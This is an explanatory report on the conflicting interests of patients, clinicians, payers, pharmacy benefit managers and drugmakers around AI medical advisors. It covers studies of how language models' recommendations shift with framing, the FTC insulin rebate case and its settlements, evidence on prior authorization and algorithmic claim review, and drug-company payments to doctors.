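# Whose interests an AI medical advisor serves when patients, clinicians and payers disagree

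## The parties to a medical decision and what each wants

An AI medical advisor is a system that recommends or explains medical options to a patient, a clinician or the staff of a payer, meaning the insurer, employer plan or public programme that pays for care. Many of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. Patients, clinicians and payers now ask these systems about the same treatments, often hoping for different answers. The companies that build or fund the systems also have their own interests. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where a patient's access to a drug can depend on several private companies.

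Patients, clinicians and payers can want different answers about growth hormone treatment. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes two short boys. An eight-year-old is below the 3rd percentile for height, produces almost no growth hormone in a stimulation test and carries a mutation that disables the hormone's gene. Treating him is uncontroversial. Whether to treat a 14-year-old is much harder to decide. His height has stayed at the 10th percentile, and his doctors can find no mutation or other cause. His bone age is 15, so he does not have extra growth left because of a delayed skeleton. His hormone level peaks at 8 in the test, which counts as deficient in the US, where a normal peak is above 10, but as normal in the many countries that set the line at 7. Treatment would mean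 about two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, for a gain in adult height that might be 2 cm or nothing.

The researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to respond to the older boy's case from the points of view of the treating physician, the insurance company and the parents, giving it the same clinical facts each time. As a paediatric endocrinologist, GPT-4 recommended the hormone. As the insurer's representative, it gave a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing it, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), which reports a talk by Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the paper.

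In this demonstration, medical facts alone did not determine the model's recommendation, and one line of instruction was enough to reverse a fluent, scientific-sounding argument. The demonstration, published in a review article, used one patient and a model released in 2023, and it gives no rate at which models switch sides. The instruction was also explicit, and a human consultant hired to argue an insurer's side would have done the same. The case does not show that any company secretly steers patients.

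Later models respond to much weaker cues about who is describing the case. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude on 67 hospital cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, each worded four ways. When a third person described the case, all three models gave a firm recommendation every time. When the patient described it and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude gave no firm recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases, while ChatGPT hedged at most once under any wording. All three also recommended surgical clipping less often when the patient described the case, though leaving the aneurysm alone remained the most common advice under every wording.

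### Who the parties are and how they earn their money

Economists call someone who acts on another's behalf an agent, and the person they act for the principal. (An "AI agent", software that carries out tasks by itself, is a separate usage.) For an AI advisor, a principal is a party on whose behalf it acts or whose instructions it follows. When a patient sees a human doctor privately, the same person usually fits both descriptions. With an AI advisor they can easily be different parties, because the operator, the organization that deploys the model in its own product, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally do not see. A patient may type the question after a hospital or an insurer has already set the model's role. That role was visible in the growth-hormone demonstration, but in a product it could be in the system prompt.

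The patient wants to get better, to live longer, or sometimes just to take fewer pills and be left in peace. Patients pay for care through premiums or taxes, and in the United States they usually pay a share of the bill as well. When insurance covers most of that bill, an extra treatment with a small chance of helping can seem worth the price to the patient but not to whoever pays the rest. When the patient is a child, the parents usually give consent, and they may care more or less than the child does about an outcome such as height.

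Clinicians want their patients to do well, but they also have to earn a living, keep to a schedule and avoid lawsuits. Paying doctors for each service rewards them for doing more, while paying a fixed yearly sum per patient rewards them for doing less. A flat salary weakens both incentives, although the hospital that pays it still has to consider its own revenue. According to Harvard Magazine, Kohane worries that hospitals, because their margins are thin, may favour AI that improves billing or expands high-revenue specialties.

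A private insurer collects premiums, pays claims and keeps part of what remains. US law makes most insurers spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on care and on improving its quality, which reduces but does not eliminate what they gain by refusing claims. Many large employers fund claims themselves and pay an insurer a fee to run the plan, so the employer keeps the money saved when a claim is refused. A public programme has no shareholders but still has to work within a budget. Kohane estimates that a 3 percent fall in approval rates across the system could redirect billions of dollars.

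A company called a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) often stands between payer and pharmacy, negotiating drug prices and running drug coverage for the payer. It earns fees and, under some contracts, a share of the rebates that drugmakers pay after a sale, often in exchange for a good place on the plan's list of covered drugs. The drugmaker earns money when someone takes its product, so it needs a clinician to prescribe it and a payer to cover it. In the case of the 14-year-old, the drugmaker therefore wants the same answer as the hopeful boy, though for a different reason.

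AI has added two more parties, the developer and the operator. The developer trains the model and earns money from subscriptions, usage fees or advertising. The operator builds a product on the model and wants its customers to renew. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. When they are separate companies, the operator's paying customer may not be the person asking for advice. For example, a firm that sells a claims-review tool to insurers keeps its contract by satisfying insurers.

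### Values, budgets and conflicts of interest

These parties often disagree because they have different values, even though nobody has been paid to take a side. Yu and colleagues borrow a distinction from decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty. It separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, which is how much a particular person values it. The boy and his endocrinologist can agree on the chance of an extra 2 cm and still disagree about the injections, because the boy thinks even the possibility is worth the trouble. A harsher example comes from psychiatry, where two psychiatrists with nothing to gain either way may disagree about whether to hold a patient in hospital against her will, because one gives more weight to her safety and the other to her freedom.

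Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured how common such differences are. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that trade off autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between the individual and the public). Twenty-five physicians each chose one option in every case, and 12 language models answered every case ten times. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in the typical case. Most models' overall priorities fell within the physicians' range, but when many patients consult one popular model, they get the same judgment instead of the range they would get from different doctors.

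AI models differ in how aggressive their recommendations are. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, had four models rate their own recommendations from 1, the most conservative, to 5, the most aggressive. With no patient preference stated, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. Basu then added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The study was a small pilot with two patient cases, each run once. Newer versions have since replaced the models, and nobody checked the ratings against a clinician's. An aggressive default does not prove a commercial motive, because the many human choices made in training can produce such a default without anyone wanting to sell anything.

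A payer can have a legitimate reason to refuse a treatment when money is shared, at least where the rule is public, applies to similar patients alike and returns the savings to the common pool. For example, a public programme with a fixed budget might pay for an expensive drug only after a patient has tried a cheap one that works for most people. Some patients will lose weeks on the wrong drug, but the programme can treat other people with the money it saves. In making this trade-off, the payer does a job that the patient's own doctor is badly placed to do.

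Language models seem to have learned some of this division of labour. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) varied who would make the final decision in a set of ethical cases. Models were more likely to pick the next step that served the patient's wishes or the patient's good when the decision-maker was an individual or a medical team, and more likely to favour justice when it was a committee. Whether an advisor supports spending shared money on one patient can therefore depend on who it assumes will make the decision, a detail an operator can supply.

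An advisor has a conflict of interest when it, or whoever controls it, gains from advice that may be worse for the person advised. This applies to a doctor who sends a patient with ordinary back pain to a scanning centre the doctor partly owns. The conflict exists even if the scan is the right choice and the doctor sincerely believes that it is. The patient cannot easily tell whether the doctor would have given the same advice without owning a share.

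These categories overlap in real refusals. An insurer that refuses to cover the 14-year-old's treatment may believe that ordinary short stature is not a disease, may want to protect money that sicker children need, or may want to keep more of the premium as profit. For a commercial insurer, the last two motives are hard to separate because the same refusal serves both. Approvals deserve the same suspicion, because a drugmaker profits from them. GPT-4's rationale for denial would read the same under any of these motives, so a reader who wants to identify the motive has to find out who set the instructions and who keeps the money.

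### Who deploys AI advisors, and who pays for them

AI advisors fall into five rough types. The table gives the usual arrangement in the United States, and individual products depart from it.

| Type of AI advisor | Who deploys it | Who usually pays | Who asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | An AI company | Subscribers; in some products, advertisers | Patients and families |
| Clinicians' reference tool | A specialist company or medical publisher | Clinicians and hospitals, or drug and device advertisers | Clinicians |
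| Insurer's assistant for members | The insurer or its contractor | The insurer | Patients |
| Payer's review tool | The payer or its contractor | The payer | The payer's staff |
| Software inside medical records | A hospital or practice | The hospital or practice | Clinicians, often without asking |

The reference tools get their money from quite different sources. OpenEvidence, the best known, is free to US clinicians with a federal provider number and is funded by advertising from drug and medical-device companies, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which draws on reporting by NBC News. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, also takes drug advertising, while UpToDate, a long-established clinical reference, does not, according to *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, by the market-research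 firm EMARKETER.

Patients who use an insurer's assistant for members are getting answers from the payer's own tool. A member who asks whether the plan covers a knee scan may well then ask whether the scan is needed, and the second answer affects the insurer's costs. Review tools serve the payer more openly by helping its staff with prior authorization, the requirement that a payer approve a treatment before it will pay. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* calls this slow and opaque process an important area for LLMs. Harvard Magazine reports that the insurer UnitedHealthcare has more than 1,000 AI applications, and a 2023 class action accuses the company of denying claims with a flawed algorithm.

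Software inside the medical record is the oldest type, and much of it is not an LLM. It is one form of clinical decision support, which gives clinicians alerts or recommendations during care. The Stanford physician Abraham Verghese has long complained that the electronic record that this software runs in came to serve billing more than patients.

An operator could build any of the five on the same general-purpose model by changing only the system prompt, the documents the model can search and the user interface.

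### How many people use them

A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026 found that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Twenty-two percent use them to look for information about treatments, 22 percent to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44 percent of adults under 30 to 17 percent of those 65 and over.

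*Poll* (2026), by the health-policy research organization KFF, found a similar 32 percent for the past year. Most of those users wanted quick advice, but some, especially younger users, turned to AI partly because they had trouble affording or reaching care. In an April 2026 Gallup survey, 14 percent of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days, which Gallup estimates represents about 14 million adults. If the AI gave these people a slanted answer, no doctor would be there to question it.

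Figures for physicians are higher but need more careful interpretation. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (AMA, 2026) covered 1,692 US physicians, and the association reports that 81 percent use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. However, one of its own charts labels the 81 percent "any awareness or use", which is broader than use alone, and much of the use is for documentation. A more relevant figure here is that nearly 40 percent use AI to summarize research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) cites a Doximity survey finding that more than half of physicians were using AI daily by November 2026. Doximity sells advertising on its own clinical platform, so it has an interest in that result.

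Physicians outside the United States also use AI. In a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, cited by EMARKETER, 92 percent used generative AI in clinical practice. ChatGPT led with 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for Gemini and 36 percent for OpenEvidence. Twelve percent said that AI shaped their clinical decisions significantly, and 61 percent said it did so to some degree.

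Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research from October 2026 on 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians submitted 270 million queries over that period. Of these, 51.9 percent concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment and management. Many were about conditions outside the clinician's specialty, where clinicians have the least knowledge to help them catch a bad answer.

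## How payers steer the choice of drugs

Payers steered patients towards some drugs and away from others long before patients could ask a chatbot about treatment. They decide how much of the price the patient pays and how much paperwork the doctor has to do. They rarely need to forbid a drug, because most people take whatever is cheap and easy to get. The preferred drug that an insurer's AI advisor shows a member was chosen through a negotiation that the member never saw.

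### From list price to pharmacy counter

The drugmaker sets a list price, the official price before any discount. It then offers the PBM a rebate, usually a percentage of that price. The net price is the list price minus the rebate and related fees. Drugmakers bid for coverage by filling in a grid, and they offer larger rebates to be the only manufacturer covered for a type of drug than to be one of several. This description comes from *In the Matter of Caremark Rx, LLC*, a 2024 complaint against three PBMs by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency.

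The PBM next draws up a formulary, the plan's list of covered drugs, and usually sorts it into tiers. In a common design, generic drugs are in the first tier and cost the patient least, preferred brands are in the second, and other brands are in the third and cost the most. A plan generally pays nothing for a drug not on the list. Employers can ask for a custom formulary, but many lack the expertise and use the PBM's standard one.

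A copay is a flat sum a patient pays, such as $25 per prescription, so patients with copays hardly notice a drug's list price. Coinsurance is a percentage of the drug's price, and a deductible is the amount a patient must spend before the plan contributes anything. Patients with coinsurance or an unmet deductible usually pay based on the price before the rebate, because the rebate goes later to the PBM and the plan. According to survey figures cited by the FTC, at least 23 percent of workers with employer drug coverage paid coinsurance on second-tier drugs in 2023, at an average rate of 26 percent.

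Payers also use step therapy and prior authorization. Under step therapy, a patient must try the payer's preferred drug before moving to another, and can move only if the first fails. Under prior authorization, the doctor must send the payer a clinical justification. A payer can apply either rule to a drug it does not prefer, so that prescribing it means a higher charge for the patient and paperwork for the doctor. When the preferred drug is a generic that works just as well, these rules save money for nearly everyone except the brand's manufacturer. They may not benefit as many people when the payer prefers a drug because its manufacturer pays a larger rebate.

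### A worked example

Suppose that two versions of one drug are medically identical and that a plan charges 25 percent coinsurance. The first version lists at $500 with a $300 rebate, of which the PBM keeps $30 and passes $270 to the plan. The second lists at $220 with no rebate. Ignoring the pharmacy's margin, the money divides like this:

| | $500 version | $220 version |
|---|---|---|
| Patient pays | $125 | $55 |
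| Plan pays, after any rebate | $105 | $165 |
| Patient and plan together pay | $230 | $220 |
| PBM earns | $30 | Nothing |
| Drugmaker receives | $200 | $220 |

The plan pays the pharmacy $375 for the $500 version and later gets $270 back, which leaves $105. The plan and the PBM therefore prefer the $500 version, while the patient prefers the $220 one. Patient and plan together pay $10 more for the $500 version, even though the drugmaker receives $20 less, because the PBM keeps $30.

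A plan manager can prefer the $500 version without wishing the patient any harm. It costs the plan $105 rather than $165, and the manager may use the saving to hold down premiums for every member. But the patient pays for that saving. If the plan charged a flat $40 copay instead, it would pay $190 for the $500 version and $180 for the $220 version, so it would prefer the $220 version. With a coinsurance rate of *c*, the plan pays 500(1 − *c*) − 270 for the $500 version and 220(1 − *c*) for the $220 version. The $500 version is cheaper for the plan whenever *c* is above 1/28, or about 3.6 percent.

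A deductible widens the split. A patient who hasn't met it pays the full $500, while the plan pays the pharmacy nothing and still collects $270. The FTC gives a similar example of a $100 drug with a 75 percent rebate. A patient with 30 percent coinsurance pays $30, but the drug's price after the rebate is only $25, so the plan ends up $5 ahead. Money here moves from sick members to healthy ones, the reverse of how insurance normally works.

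### The insulin case

In September 2024 the FTC sued the three largest pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs), Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx. The three PBMs together handle about 80 percent of US prescriptions, and their parent companies, CVS Health, Cigna and UnitedHealth Group, each also own a large insurer. The FTC alleged that the PBMs' demand for rebates had pushed up the list price of insulin and shifted the cost to patients.

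According to the FTC, formularies covered nearly every approved drug until about 2012 and used tiers to favour some of them. The PBMs then began to leave clinically effective drugs off their main formularies, and the threat of exclusion let them demand larger rebates. Drugmakers raised list prices to pay for the rebates. The list price of Novolog, a rapid-acting insulin made by Novo Nordisk, rose from $122.59 in 2012 to $289.36 in 2018. Sanofi reported that the net price of its long-acting insulin Lantus fell by about 55 percent between 2012 and 2022, while patients' average out-of-pocket cost rose by about 45 percent.

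Which insulin a patient could get depended heavily on the PBM. In 2023, Caremark's main formulary covered Novo Nordisk's rapid-acting insulins and excluded Eli Lilly's, while Express Scripts did the reverse. Doctors generally regard the two companies' products as interchangeable, so the choice itself probably did most patients little clinical harm. But "preferred" status gave no information about which insulin was better.

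In the most telling part of the case, the three PBMs favored insulins with high list prices over identical versions with lower ones. In 2018 Lilly offered the PBMs a cut in the list price of Humalog, its rapid-acting insulin, that would have left the net price unchanged. According to the FTC, none was interested. Lilly then launched an unbranded Humalog in 2019 at half the list price, and Novo Nordisk and Sanofi later did much the same with their insulins. The manufacturers set the net prices of the old and new versions roughly equal so that payers would be indifferent, but the PBMs kept the versions with high list prices on their main formularies and excluded the others. A Novo Nordisk vice president said that low-price, low-rebate insulins "don't stand a chance in this system."

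The PBMs' contracts can explain that pattern, but medical judgment cannot, because the drugs were the same. PBMs often guarantee their clients a fixed rebate on each prescription, so a switch to a low-rebate version would have left them owing clients money that no drugmaker was paying them. They also earned fees set as a percentage of the list price. The FTC points out that the PBMs could have covered both versions and kept the same rebate rate on the expensive one. That would have given patients a choice, but each patient who took the cheap version would have reduced the total rebate.

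In a motion to dismiss the FTC's case, summarized by the law firm Goodwin (2026), the PBMs argued that manufacturers set list prices and that rebates make manufacturers compete, which can lower members' costs. FTC staff partly supported this when they filed the case, saying they remained deeply troubled by drugmakers' part in raising prices. The PBMs had also told Congress that they pass on 95 to 98 percent of rebates. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Medicare Part D* (2019), found that they passed on more than 99 percent in Medicare's drug programme in 2016. State data from Texas look less favourable to the PBMs. Fifteen of them kept 9.3 percent of all rebates, fees and other payments in 2022.

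Even when a pharmacy benefit manager passes on all of its rebates, the money goes to the plan. In the Texas data, only 0.0002 percent of rebates went directly to the patients who took the drugs. Patients otherwise benefited only to the extent that their plans used the money to reduce premiums or improve coverage.

### The settlements and their critics

These allegations never went to trial. Express Scripts settled in February 2026 and Caremark in July, on similar terms. Under the FTC's proposed order, Express Scripts must stop preferring a version of a drug with a high list price over an identical version with a low one on its standard formularies. It must also offer plan sponsors (the employers and others that buy its services) a standard arrangement in which what members pay depends on the net price and fees from drugmakers no longer rise with the list price. Claims Journal's *Cigna Settles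 FTC Insulin Case, Commits to Drug Pricing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the order lasts ten years, with a monitor for the first three. Express Scripts has until January 2028 to make some of the changes, according to Manatt's *FTC Secures Settlement With Express Scripts to Lower Drug Costs*.

The FTC expects the Express Scripts deal to save patients up to $7 billion over ten years. It estimates up to $8.5 billion for Caremark, plus up to $4.5 billion more from rebates applied at the pharmacy counter. Without that extra amount, the two estimates total at most about $1.6 billion a year, roughly 0.2 percent of US spending on prescription drugs in 2023. Although that share is small, the savings would matter much more to a patient who pays coinsurance on an expensive drug.

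UnitedHealth and the FTC reached a tentative settlement in the insulin case over Optum Rx on June 12, 2026, subject to approval by the FTC's leadership (Olsen, 2026, *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case*). The agency has since withdrawn the case from litigation to consider the agreement. AJMC's *FTC Reaches Settlement With CVS Caremark to Curb Insulin Rebate Practices* (2026) described Optum Rx in July as still in active litigation, but the FTC's announcement the day before contradicts that. BioPharma Dive also reported that month that Optum Rx was still finalizing its agreement. A court has also dismissed the PBMs' lawsuit against the FTC (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Court dismisses PBMs' lawsuit against FTC following insulin settlements*).

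The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, objects in *AAI Files Comments Urging FTC to Close Loopholes* (2026) that the core prohibitions on Express Scripts cover only its standard offering, so an insurer or employer can negotiate a custom plan and keep the old arrangement. The institute also doubts that plan sponsors will enforce the order for patients, because sponsors can profit from the practices it targets and one sponsor, Cigna, is Express Scripts' parent. The worked example supports this doubt, since at 25 percent coinsurance the plan saves $60 by choosing the version that costs the patient $70 more.

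Six Democratic members of Congress complained in October 2026 that the Express Scripts and Caremark settlements brought no fines, no repayment to patients and no admission of wrongdoing, according to NCPA's *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026). (NCPA represents independent pharmacies, which have their own payment disputes with PBMs.) Financial analysts expected little disruption. A J.P. Morgan analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive judged the Express Scripts terms no larger in scope than changes Cigna was already making, so some of the estimated savings might have come without the FTC.

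The deals also have defenders. Patients For Affordable Drugs Now's *P4ADNow Responds to FTC Settlement Addressing PBM Insulin Price Gouging* (2026) welcomed the Express Scripts reforms, especially separating the PBM's pay from list prices. Bloomberg Government's commentary *FTC Express Scripts Order Completes Drug Benefit Manager Overhaul* argues that changing the incentives matters more than a fine would. American Action Forum's *PBM Policymaking via FTC Consent Agreement*, by contrast, criticizes the FTC for making policy for a whole market through a deal with one company, and says the deal leaves underlying costs untouched.

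Before the FTC sued, Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi had already cut the list prices of their insulins Humalog, Novolog and Lantus by 70 percent or more in 2023 and 2024. So the settlements matter mainly for other drugs with large rebates.

### The 2026 law

President Trump signed the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, on February 3, one day before the Express Scripts deal. The act addresses the same incentives through separate rules for Medicare's drug plans and employers' plans. Most of these rules have not yet taken effect.

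Medicare is the public programme for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people, and Part D is its drug coverage. From January 1, 2028, pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) that work for Part D plans may earn only flat fees, set at fair market value, for services they perform. The fees may not depend on a drug's price, its rebate or its place on the formulary. PBMs must file detailed annual reports from July 2028, and Part D plans must admit any pharmacy that accepts reasonable contract terms from January 2029, according to Crowell & Moring's *Consolidated Appropriations Act Introduces Sweeping Reforms for Pharmacy Benefit Managers* (2026). Medicare's administrators must ask pharmacies and others for their views on those terms by April 1, 2027, according to Frier Levitt's *FTC’s Caremark Settlement*.

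PBMs that serve employer plans will have to hand over all rebates and similar payments, keeping only genuine service fees, and report on prices and payments at least twice a year. Morgan Lewis' *Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2026* (2026) dates both duties to plan years that begin on or after August 3, 2028, which means January 1, 2029 for plans that follow the calendar year. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, dates the rebate rule about a year earlier, to January 2028. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, probably already requires PBMs to disclose all their compensation for new and renewed contracts. It also places duties on the people who run the plans.

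Full pass-through removes the PBM's conflict of interest but strengthens the plan's. In the worked example, if the PBM hands over the whole $300, the $500 version costs the plan $75 instead of $105. Patient and plan together then pay $200, less than the $220 that the other version costs, and the PBM no longer has a reason to prefer either. But the patient still pays $125 for the $500 version, compared with $55 for the other, and the plan now saves $90 by choosing the $500 version, up from $60.

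Patients benefit only if their share is based on the net price. With full pass-through, the patient pays 25 percent of the $200 net price, or $50, and the plan pays the other $150. Both then pay slightly less for the $500 version than for the $220 one. The FTC's settlements require Express Scripts and Caremark to offer something close to this arrangement, but plan sponsors do not have to choose it.

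### What restrictions do to patients

The best evidence on prior authorization for drugs comes from *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023). A simple comparison of plans would be misleading, because doctors who prescribe a restricted drug may have different patients from doctors who do not. The study instead relies on the fact that Medicare randomly assigns many low-income people to default Part D plans, which require authorization for different drugs. Similar people therefore face different restrictions by chance.

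When a drug required authorization, its use fell by 26.8 percent. About half of the deterred patients took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. Drug spending fell by $96 per person per year, or 3.6 percent, while the paperwork cost about $10, for a net saving of roughly $86.

Payers can fairly cite this as evidence that prior authorization saves far more than it costs to run, but it does not show whether patients who went without the drug were better or worse off. Some may have had little need for it, and others may have given up on a drug that would have helped. The study also covers only people with low incomes, who pay little for their drugs and may find it harder than others to pursue approval.

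The evidence of harm is more direct for serious illness. In 2003 Maine's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, began to require authorization and step therapy for some newer antipsychotics. *Use of Atypical Antipsychotic Drugs for Schizophrenia in Maine Medicaid Following a Policy Change* (Soumerai, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) found that patients who started treatment under the policy had a 29 percent higher risk of treatment discontinuity. The savings were small, and Maine dropped the policy after eight months. A gap in treatment can lead to relapse in schizophrenia, so a delay can be much more dangerous than it would be with an allergy tablet.

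High charges can harm patients even when the payer doesn't refuse to cover a drug. Medicare Part D once gave new 65-year-olds the same drug allowance for the calendar year whatever month they joined, so people born early in the year had to spread it over more months before their charges jumped. *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing* (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2024) used this difference to find that each $100 cut in the monthly allowance raised monthly mortality by 13.9 percent. Congress has since capped yearly out-of-pocket spending in Part D, so Medicare patients no longer face that jump, but the result is still a warning about how people respond when a drug suddenly costs more. The FTC cites an estimate that 1.3 million US adults skipped, delayed or reduced insulin doses in 2021 because of cost.

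In the American Medical Association's December 2024 survey of 1,000 physicians, 93 percent said that prior authorization delays care and 29 percent said that it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. Doctors have reason to dislike prior authorization because they do the paperwork, so these figures are better evidence of how common delays are than of how often patients are harmed.

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurers' alternative to traditional Medicare. Thirteen percent of the refused authorization requests met Medicare's own coverage rules, which implies that most of the refusals were correct under those rules. Most patients never find out whether their own refusal was correct. KFF's analysis of 2023 data found that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests, fully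 or in part, and that patients or doctors appealed fewer than 12 percent of them. The plans reversed their decision in more than 80 percent of the appeals. People presumably appeal their strongest cases, so the reversal rate would be lower if every refusal were appealed.

### When an algorithm does the reviewing

Software makes it cheaper to review requests, so payers can review more of them. The best-known dispute over such software concerns nursing care, but the same issues arise with drugs. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers had pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's prediction. If so, managers were treating a forecast of the average patient's recovery as a limit on each patient's care.

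Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota that November. They allege that it used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgment even though patients won more than 90 percent of appeals, knowing that only about 0.2 percent of patients would appeal. The 90 percent figure covers only refusals that someone challenged, so it is not the algorithm's error rate. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. Both rest on the insurer's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case then moved into discovery, in which each side must produce internal documents, without a ruling on whether the algorithm wrongly cut off anyone's care.

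A Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing fits the families' account, but other policies also changed in those years, and the figures cannot isolate the effect of nH Predict. Federal rules in force since January 2024 require Medicare Advantage plans to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Under Medicare's guidance on these rules, an algorithm may assist with a decision, but its prediction alone cannot justify ending care.

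Medicare has brought private reviewers and AI into its traditional programme, which had seldom required prior authorization. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to end in December 2031. It covers procedures and devices that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A doctor can request approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays.

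The technology companies that run these reviews receive a share of the spending they avert. This is a conflict of interest, because a company can earn more from a wrong refusal than from a right approval. As safeguards, Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make any refusal, lets doctors resubmit requests, and ties part of a company's pay to the quality of its work. Medicare does have a real problem to address, since its spending on skin substitutes has risen sharply to billions of dollars a year. A flat fee per review would have addressed it without giving the companies a financial stake in the decision.

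California has gone furthest in regulating the AI tools themselves. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect on January 1, 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. The tool must draw on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not solely on group data, and state regulators can inspect it. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

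Such state laws miss many patients because federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and self-funded plans, in which employers pay claims themselves. According to the FTC, about 65 percent of employees with employer coverage were in self-funded plans in 2023. The required human review may also be cursory, since SB 1120 requires a professional to make the decision but sets no minimum time for it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not stop anyone from getting care.

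## How drug-company money changes prescribing

Payers steer doctors mostly through prices and paperwork. Drug companies lack that power, so they try to persuade doctors instead. US drug firms spent more than $27 billion on marketing in 2012, with 85 percent of it aimed at physicians, according to *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020). The largest share, $15 billion, paid for face-to-face promotion, in which a sales representative visits a practice, talks about a drug and often brings lunch.

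Since August 2013 a federal law, the Sunshine Act, has required drug companies to report their gifts and fees to doctors for a public database called Open Payments. Researchers can match these payments with each doctor's prescriptions in Medicare Part D. Between 2013 and 2015 companies reported nearly four million payments connected with Part D drugs. More than 95 percent were for food, worth $16 on average, and 29 percent of Part D physicians received at least one payment.

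### Meals and prescriptions

Doctors who accept even one meal from a drug company are more likely to prescribe the drug it promotes than doctors who accept none. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, studied 279,669 physicians who wrote Medicare prescriptions in 2013. They took the most-prescribed brand in each of four drug classes and compared doctors who had accepted a meal promoting it with doctors who had not, adjusting for specialty, practice setting and how much each doctor prescribed. The meals cost less than $20 on average. Among doctors who had accepted a single meal, the odds of choosing the promoted drug over its rivals were 1.18 times as high as among doctors who had accepted none for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 1.52 times for olmesartan and 1.70 times for nebivolol, both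 blood pressure drugs, and 2.18 times for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

A large odds ratio can mean only a small change in a drug's share of prescriptions when the drug is rarely prescribed. Desvenlafaxine made up 0.6 percent of prescriptions in its class, and an odds ratio of 2.18 raises that share to about 1.3 percent. Rosuvastatin's own odds ratio raises its share from 8.8 percent to about 10.2 percent.

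DeJong and colleagues call their result an association, not cause and effect. The prescriptions they counted cover all of 2013, but the payment records begin only in August, so many of the prescriptions came before the recorded meals. Physicians may also choose to attend events about drugs they already prefer, as Dr. Steinbrook, an editor at the journal that published the study, noted in comments quoted by the medical news site MDedge. Companies, in turn, monitor what doctors prescribe and court the heaviest prescribers. Carey and colleagues found that doctors who would later receive a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9 percent more of it, measured by cost, than doctors who never received one.

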